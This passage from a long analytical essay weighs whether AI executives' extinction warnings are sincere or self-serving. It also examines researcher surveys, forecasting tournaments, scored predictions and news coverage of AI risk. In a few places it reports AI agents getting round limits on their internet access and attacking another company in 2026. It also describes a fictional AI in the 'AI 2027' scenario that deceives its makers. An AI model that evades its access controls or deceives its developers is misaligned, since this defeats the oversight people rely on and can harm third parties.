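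"Machines of Loving Grace," a long essay on AI's benefits, changed the tone. Amodei explained that he had said little about those benefits before, partly because executives who talk about them can sound like propagandists. But he also wrote that most people underestimated how bad the risks could be, and he withdrew none of his earlier warnings.

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei warned again about the dangers of AI and asked for laws requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. But he now called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". His account of the danger has stayed much the same since 2023, but his view of a slowdown has changed twice. The break-ins of summer 2026 are an obvious reason for the second change, though his critics point instead to Anthropic's share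 sale.

### Musk and Hassabis

Musk has described the danger in similar terms since 2014, and he was an early funder of safety research. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records his gift of $10 million, made when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

The remedies Musk proposes have changed much more. He asked for regulation in 2017 and signed the pause letter in March 2023. But he had registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, almost three weeks before the letter became public. When he launched the company that July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build a safe version. In 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, and in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei about a slower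 pace.

Hassabis has been more consistent. In 2023 he said the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. In 2026 he still wanted an international body, although one led by the United States. His position on military use has changed more. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the new policy and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

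### Three accusations and a general defence

People who call these warnings a sales pitch may mean that the warnings advertise the product, distract from the harm it already does, or help to win rules that shut out rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all three accusations and calls them "clearly false".

Alexander starts with experts who have no company to promote. The best example is Bengio, a founder of modern AI who has spent most of his career at a university. Surveys of researchers also find widespread concern. Alexander adds Hinton, and says that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years before he resigned to speak freely, but his resignation supports Alexander's point almost as well as never having worked there would.

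Alexander also cites people who left despite the financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, points out that a former employee who speaks out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Few of these, however, would make up for losing shares in a company close to a trillion-dollar flotation.

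Alexander's best evidence is about Amodei. A 62-page record survives of a discussion of superintelligence that Amodei had with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the growing number of AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, as an adviser, and Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. The coalition plan was close to what Amodei proposed in September 2026, so he cannot have invented it for the share sale.

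The same evidence is weaker for Altman, who published his warning only shortly before he had an AI company. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests Altman was sincere, because he expressed the same worry in private. It also shows how quickly the worry became a reason to start a company. That June he joked in public that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

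This record makes it very unlikely that executives made up the danger to sell AI, but it does not show why they mention it on some occasions and not others.

### Warnings as advertising

The communication scholar Serazio argues that warnings about AI work as advertising, on the reasoning that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle work emails. He says the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that warnings help with this whether or not anyone intends them to.

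If he is right, the companies with the most AI to sell should be the most eager to warn about it, but most of the largest have played down the danger. In 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an all-powerful AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven, though Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry and would profit more than most if people believed AI was immensely powerful. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

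A start-up may have more to gain from frightening people than a large company with a reputation to protect, because it needs recruits and attention. A laboratory that promises to handle a terrible danger responsibly attracts talented people who worry about that danger. This explanation fits OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic for most of its history, but it fits Altman's later conduct less well, since he said less about extinction as he sought ever larger investments.

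The companies' paid advertising is also very different from their warnings. Serazio studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes offer help with a book club or a child's fan letter. This finding fits poorly with his argument, because if executives thought fear sold subscriptions, they would presumably use it in their advertising.

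Kantrowitz thinks the warnings are bad for business because they encourage politicians to call for pauses and oppose data centres, when both OpenAI and Anthropic have to grow fast to justify their valuations. If this is marketing, he writes, "it's a massive failure". However, the warnings could have been meant as marketing even if they backfired. Investors and voters may also react differently, and an executive could accept some hostility from voters in return for a higher share price. AI shares fell during the September warnings, which is some evidence that the warnings don't raise share prices, but Anthropic still sold its own shares successfully two months later.

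The prospectus for that sale is a better guide to whether the warnings are a sales pitch, because Anthropic wrote it for people deciding whether to buy. It mentions existential risk only briefly, among the risks that a company must disclose by law. Lawyers include such passages mainly to protect the company if investors sue. A company using the danger to attract buyers would probably feature it more prominently.

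The claim that these warnings are a sales pitch is most plausible when the danger is a capability customers would pay for, such as Mythos's skill at finding security flaws. A bank's head of security might read Anthropic's warning about that skill as a product description. British government testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed, so the warning may have been advertising and still been accurate. A warning that some future system might kill people is much harder to use as a sales pitch.

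A column in GZERO Media makes a different argument about money. Anthropic and OpenAI were borrowing heavily and could not finance and build data centres as fast as they wanted, so a slowdown that applied to everyone would ease the pressure on them. The writer thinks their leaders exaggerated real risks, some strategically and others without realising it. If this explanation is right, companies short of money or computers should favour a slowdown more than those with plenty. That fits Zuckerberg, who can pay for data centres out of Meta's advertising revenue and did not see the need for a slowdown, but it does not fit Musk, who supported a slowdown despite having built some of the largest data centres in the world.

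Anthropic raises money so often that almost any statement Amodei has made since 2023 came within a few months of a new investment. The timing of his warnings therefore proves little by itself about whether they are a sales pitch.

### Warnings as a distraction

Earlier research gives little support to the idea that extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms, but executives might still hope that it will. Kayser-Bril compares them with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and, faced with evidence that smoking was dangerous, decided to ask for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a new way to cause the same delay, by filling the discussion with dangers that may never arrive. He thinks they probably didn't plan this at a secret meeting, but saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

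He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe. He means this to show how unusual the AI companies' strategy is, but it also raises a problem for his argument. Other dangerous industries have had decades and strong incentives to discover that predicting disaster keeps regulators away, yet none seems to have tried it.

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman let Blumenthal turn the discussion from extinction to jobs, and went on to talk about disinformation in elections. This suggests that he was not trying to distract senators from present harms, though the hearing gave him an ideal opportunity to do so.

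Amodei's testimony from that July fits the charge better. He gave bias, privacy and copyright a paragraph, said Congress was already considering proposals on them, and spent most of the remaining pages on biological weapons and national security. But he also listed bias, misinformation, privacy and child safety among the things his proposed safety tests could cover, which he would probably not have done if he were trying to keep regulators away from present harms.

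### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Two years later David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both men had a stake in the debate. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and had much to lose from licensing requirements, and Sacks was a technology investor working for a president who opposed regulation.

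A licence can protect the companies that already have one. They can afford lawyers and testers, they know the officials, and they can keep selling while a new competitor waits for approval. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* suggested in 2023 that Altman had made "a smart maneuver", since a company that expects regulation is wise to help shape it.

But GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Such a rule would exempt a small start-up, at least until it became good enough to compete. If the thresholds for oversight stay fixed while computing gets cheaper, more newcomers will cross them, and the rule could become a barrier after all. It therefore matters a great deal who can adjust the thresholds.

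The capture theory also doesn't easily explain why Altman turned against prior approval in 2025. OpenAI then had one of the most popular products in the world, so a licensing system would have protected it more than at any earlier time.

The request that would most obviously hurt competitors is for limits on chip exports, which Amodei has sought since 2023. These limits make it harder for Chinese laboratories to match Anthropic. His stated reason is national security. He also told senators that the limits would give America "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic would profit if Congress adopted the export limits without the strict rules.

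### Lobbying and political money

Executives' general calls for regulation matter less than what their companies do when someone drafts a law. In 2022, while the EU was working on its AI Act, OpenAI argued for looser rules. It told officials in a document that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" in itself, and it wanted the strictest rules to apply to particular uses. *Time* published the document in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for a strict licensing system, which nobody in the US was about to introduce.

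In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for mandatory testing a year earlier, wanted the bill changed to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. A company can sincerely want regulation and still object to a particular bill, but if it objects to every bill that comes close to passing, the effect is the same as opposing regulation altogether.

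After that, the two companies' positions on regulation diverged. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That June, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that the ban was "far too blunt". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, whose strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This would be a strange strategy for regulatory capture, because the law burdens Anthropic and spares its smallest rivals. But Anthropic did have the advantage of already publishing the kind of safety plan the law requires, so it would have little extra work to do.

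The companies and their leaders have also spent money on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the largest models. Meta set up funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

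These donations do not look like a single industry plot, since most of the money from AI companies and their investors has gone to people who say the danger is exaggerated. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his donation is still awkward for Altman, because OpenAI was publicly asking for "sensible regulation" while its president paid to defeat people who wrote it. Anthropic's donation is better evidence of sincerity because it made the company enemies in the White House. It may also serve Anthropic's interests if voters and customers come to prefer the AI company that seems responsible.

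### Promises kept and dropped

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had given up little and received a good deal of praise for the promise, which is what the advertising theory would predict.

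Anthropic's record is mixed. It finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic may have given up the lead in the consumer market by waiting, so the delay is one of the best signs that its founders meant what they said. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it tightened security, as promised, when it could no longer rule out that a new model might help people make biological weapons.

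In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development on its own, and said it might carry on if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while rivals raced ahead. Within days, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and lost a contract worth up to $200 million, so the company's conduct that week could support either a cynical or an admiring view of it.

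Others have broken smaller promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety information until weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at the Seoul summit. xAI missed its own deadline for a safety policy. Kayser-Bril complains that none of the executives who signed the pause letter kept to it, but Musk may have kept to its terms while using the time to catch up. The letter did not cover xAI's first model, released in November 2023, because the model was weaker than GPT-4.

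In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The pauses cost OpenAI money and gave competitors time. But they came after its agents had attacked another company, and while Congress was investigating, so a chief executive who cared only about lawsuits might have paused training too.

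### Telling belief from advantage

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. Andreessen borrowed the idea in 2023 and cast AI executives as the bootleggers. But an executive can have both moral and commercial reasons for warning about AI. When Coxon insisted that the fear inside the laboratories was "not a marketing stunt", Serazio answered that the risks and the rewards could both be real.

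Fear of AI and a business interest in it often go together because of who ends up running AI companies. Amodei told the Senate that he built AI despite the danger because its benefits would be great, because America's adversaries would build it anyway, and because the best safety research needs the most powerful models. Someone who shared his fears but rejected these arguments would not be running an AI company. The people in charge are therefore mostly those who have reconciled their fears with the business, and they may be sincere even though this position benefits them.

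A leader who believes the warnings and one who only wants a commercial advantage would usually act the same way, so only the cases where they would act differently help show whether the warnings are sincere. It would be strong evidence of sincerity if a company that was ahead delayed a profitable model before any scandal and without waiting for its rivals, or if a company supported the final text of a law that cost it more than it cost its competitors. It would be strong evidence of insincerity if executives lobbied privately against rules they had requested in public, or told investors that the danger was small while telling senators that it was large.

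Internal documents would help most in judging whether company leaders believe their warnings, because people have less reason to perform in them than in speeches. Altman's emails became public only because Musk sued him. Minutes of meetings about when to publish a warning would help, as would budgets showing how much computing power safety teams received.

Researchers could also date every public warning since 2015 and compare the dates with funding rounds, votes on bills and alarming test results. It would support Serazio if the warnings clustered before funding rounds, and Alexander if they followed alarming test results. The warnings of September 2026 don't favor either view, because they came a few weeks after the break-ins and a few weeks before the biggest share sale in Anthropic's history.

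## How well each side's forecasts have held up

An executive can sincerely believe a warning that turns out to be wrong. Over the past ten years, it has become possible to check many forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and every side has made some bad ones. The forecast of extinction can't be checked yet, so people argue about it mostly by quoting probabilities.

### Where the 10% comes from

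AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the risk at 10%. Since 2016, Katja Grace has led four such surveys of people who publish at top AI conferences. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), her team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

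The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer had been 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

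A median of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of everyone dying. The question also covers a future in which people survive but lose control of their future, and it sets no deadline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction, which would require some further way of killing the survivors.

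The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In the 2023 survey, one group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. A disaster from one cause cannot be likelier than the same disaster from any cause, so naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

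Answers about dates are even less stable. In the latest survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for automating every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it did not specify how extinction would happen. However, the wording that did name a cause produced a higher figure, so naming one might not make the results less alarming.

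Low response is a more serious problem, which a reader raised when Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If everyone who ignored the latest invitation would have answered zero, only about 4% of the people contacted would put the chance at 10% or more. That extreme case is very unlikely, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share lies between 4% and 51%.

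The AI Impacts sample may also leave out some of the most worried people, because staff at the leading companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. In an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance at about 50% before the event began, in answer to nearly the same question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

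### Forecasters who would not budge

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting politics and economics. They worked in teams for months, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

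The institute then tried a smaller group of 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the other group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side had heard the other's best arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain much of the gap.

Superforecasters do see serious risks from AI, including disasters smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Superforecasters seem to doubt mainly that such a disaster could grow until it killed everyone.

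### The 3% who name extinction first

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their greatest worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories. Existential risk came to 3.4%, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

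They counted several related worries separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, and probably less, because one answer could go into several categories. Non-response is an even bigger problem here than in the AI Impacts survey. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis covers only 4.3% of the people invited.

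The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is compatible with the one by AI Impacts, although they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could see the future and present their own result as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative risks. AI Impacts asked how likely outcomes were, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worried people most. Someone who gives a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment at some unknown date may worry more about the fake videos already reaching voters. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. Of them, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

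The same researcher could even give a 3% chance of literal extinction by 2100, as the tournament's specialists did, without contradiction, because that outcome is narrower and has a deadline. The superforecasters gave 0.38% on the same question, so they and the specialists really did disagree.

Headlines also leave out the conditions on individual estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no deadline for his 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic experts on the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knew enough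 to give a figure.

### Probabilities with nothing behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with those who gave no figure. In a 2024 essay, they argued that there are three ways to justify a probability and that none of them works for extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of a species building something smarter than itself. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligence would do.

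Superforecasters earn their track records on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, where the chances are seldom extremely small. To check whether someone's 1% should have been 0.01%, you would need to count how many of hundreds of their 1% forecasts came true. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a blunter version of the criticism, that people who state a p(doom) are "just giving you their gut feeling".

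Agreement on a number is weak evidence that it is right if people are copying one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and found that their answers clustered near 10%, whereas researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models may have learned the figure people quote most often.

The usual reply is that governments still have to choose a policy, and that leaving AI alone is a policy that makes sense only if the risk is small enough. A reader of Hanania's newsletter argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to make the chance far smaller. Another pointed out that some optimists' estimates may be low because they expect governments to restrain AI, so it would be circular to use those estimates as an argument against restraint.

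This reply works well for modest precautions, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, which would be worthwhile even if the risk were well below 1%. It works less well for a permanent ban, which might be justified by a 17% risk but not by a 0.38% one. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, a government would need better evidence than a survey median to impose such a drastic measure.

### Predictions that have come due

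The table covers forecasts from all four parties and some from researchers and professional forecasters. It is a selection of well-known claims, so it can't show which party is most accurate overall.

| Date | Who | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers, in the first AI Impacts survey | AI will write a good high-school essay by about 2026 | ChatGPT could do it in 2022 |
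| November 2016 | Hinton, later an extinction warner | AI will outdo radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the job; software is good at some kinds of scan |
| 2020 | Bender and Alexander Koller | A system that has learned only from text will fail when someone needs advice in a new emergency | Chatbots give such advice, though most have had other training too |
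| August 2021 | Professional forecasters | 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 50% |
| January 2022 | LeCun, capability sceptic | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Chatbots answered this correctly within about a year |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky and Christiano, extinction warners | At least a 16% chance (Yudkowsky) or 8% (Christiano) that AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It did so in July 2025 |
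| March 2022 | Marcus, capability sceptic | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress; models still make things up |
| December 2022 | Marcus | The first death linked to a chatbot may come in 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reported one in March 2023 |
| January 2024 | Émile Torres, present-harm critic | AI could already seriously undermine American democracy | No good evidence that it decided the 2024 election |
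| November 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao | The hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg, accelerationist | AI will probably work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | AI now writes much of some companies' code; "mid-level" has no agreed test |
| March 2025 | Amodei, extinction warner | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in a year | Missed both dates |
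| April 2025 | "AI 2027" | A month-by-month path to superintelligence | By its authors' grading, 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| September 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, capability sceptics | Controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" | They withdrew this after the break-ins |

Hinton's forecast is the best-known failure. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts, and Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, which a program that reads one kind of scan well does not do. Hinton had misjudged the job more than the technology, the sort of mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would predict.

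The sceptics made the opposite mistake when they said which abilities were out of reach. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages it overhears. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller were arguing about what it takes to understand language, and they can still say that a chatbot doesn't understand its own advice, but their prediction of how such a system would perform has failed. LeCun can similarly say that a correct answer about tables is not knowledge of tables, but he chose the example because he expected the machine to get it wrong.

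Marcus's forecasts are harder to judge. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making neural networks bigger would not be enough to make them trustworthy, and they needed to be combined with systems that handle symbols and rules. Within about a year, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made the title look wrong. But companies have since connected their models to conventional software, such as programs that run code, and Marcus says this vindicates him. He has also made a clearer forecast, in a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

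Amodei's dates were wrong even for his own company. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after his prediction. That is Anthropic's own count, and most employers probably use AI less than Anthropic does. Still, many programmers thought the prediction absurd in March 2025, and it came much closer to the truth than they expected.

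The "AI 2027" team graded its own forecasts in February 2026. For example, it had predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best models reached about 75%. Most of its descriptions of what AI would be like were more accurate than its numerical forecasts. In April 2026 the team shortened its timelines again. The scenario's most important events, including the discovery that a fictional AI called Agent-4 has been deceiving its makers, take place in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

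### Forecasters who were too slow

When the institute checked the forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due, it found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and reading tests. The superforecasters, despite their reputation, underestimated it by more than the specialists did. They had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' views on what AI will be able to do, but the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

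Progress in AI has also surprised researchers in the field. According to Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, the 2023 respondents expected AI to need more than ten years to wire a new house or solve a long-standing mystery in mathematics. AI solved long-open mathematical problems less than three years later, but electricians still wire new houses.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a suspected bias in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts respondents have instead shortened their estimates. They expected machines to beat people at every task in 45 years when surveyed in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. They seem to be responding to events, although their last two estimates fall within the 15-to-25-year range.

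Forecasts of AGI itself may never be clearly proved right or wrong. In April 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025. Few people would say that happened. But Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, all given the same definition of AGI, in which 22.3% said AGI already existed and 3.9% said it was impossible.

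### Why none of this confirms extinction

The best-tested claims are about what AI can do by a certain date. People who expected fast progress have done better than those who named things AI would never do, though they often set their dates too early. Claims about how quickly AI will change people's work have been tested more fairly in some occupations than in others, and the case of radiologists is a warning against inferring changes in work from changes in what AI can do. The break-ins of 2026 gave some support to the claim that AI agents would get around controls while pursuing a goal.

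But superhuman AI is only the first of the five premises in the argument for extinction, and correct forecasts of AI's abilities do little to support the other four. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, as Zuckerberg expects, that will confirm what he and Yudkowsky agree on but won't resolve their disagreement. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, so nobody has yet observed the kind of system the extinction warning is about.

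Waiting will not help much either. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% should, if humanity survives the decade, still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of having been right. Williams's estimate of 70% within three years would be much easier to test. Someone who began with even odds between 70% and 0.1% should, after three years of survival, give the 70% figure only a 23% chance. But Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and a government that took his estimate seriously would try to bring about one or the other, in which case survival would not count against it.

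A bet on extinction is awkward to arrange because nobody can collect if it happens. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

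## What the press printed and what the public believes

People outside the field learn about AI from the news, social media and films, and few ever see a survey of AI researchers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an American survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television or social media. In another survey it cites, only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. Studies of news coverage and repeated public polls give a rough idea of how far the fear of extinction spread and how much people care about it.

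### Mostly good news until 2022

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *The New York Times* from January 1986 to June 2016. They paid people online to read the paragraphs that mentioned AI and judge how optimistic each one was and which hopes or fears it contained. Coverage of AI grew sharply from 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. Towards the end, worries about control, ethics and jobs became more common, as did hopes for medicine and education.

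The average paragraph in *The New York Times* showed no panic about AI in those years, although accelerationists say there is a panic about every important technology. One newspaper with educated readers is a narrow sample, but Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed the other studies and found that most of them also judged the coverage positive overall.

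A few people supplied much of this coverage. In one sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets, Cade Metz, who later broke the news of Hinton's resignation, had written more than 200. Another study found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, and that journalists favoured experts from industry over academics. This gives some support to Philip Ball's complaint that journalists defer to the people who build the technology.

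### The year around ChatGPT

Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after it, from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The researchers left out newspapers that charge for access because they wanted to know what ordinary readers saw.

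Software then labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kinds of situation they described. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images contains a "Warning", with the artists as its speaker. Linguists call such a pattern a semantic frame. Semantic frames are much narrower than the frames that people in this debate put on events, but they are easier to count.

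The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, just over six times as many, although the paper's abstract says ten times. Some of the increase may be because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

The share of articles with at least one frame about danger, which could include crime or weapons, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the later articles also mentioned AI more often, which gave the software more chances to find a danger in each. A fairer measure is the share of danger frames among all frames, which rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share of warnings tripled. The growth in coverage mattered more than any change in its tone. At these rates, the sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month that mentioned some danger to about 377.

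Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was often neutral or protected against some other danger. Much of the change came from stories about fraud and cheating at school, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

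Despite the paper's title, Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to show that ChatGPT caused all this. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and Hinton's resignation also fell in the second six months, which ended the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Some of the extra warnings must be reports of those events.

In another result relevant to present-harm critics, sentences in which AI thinks or speaks fell from 3.22% of the total before the launch to 2.33% after it. Journalists therefore did not become more likely to write about AI as if it were a person, although readers saw five times as many such sentences because there were so many more articles. The method counts only thinking and communicating, so it would probably miss a sentence saying that a model "went rogue".

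### Vacuum cleaners and the end of the world

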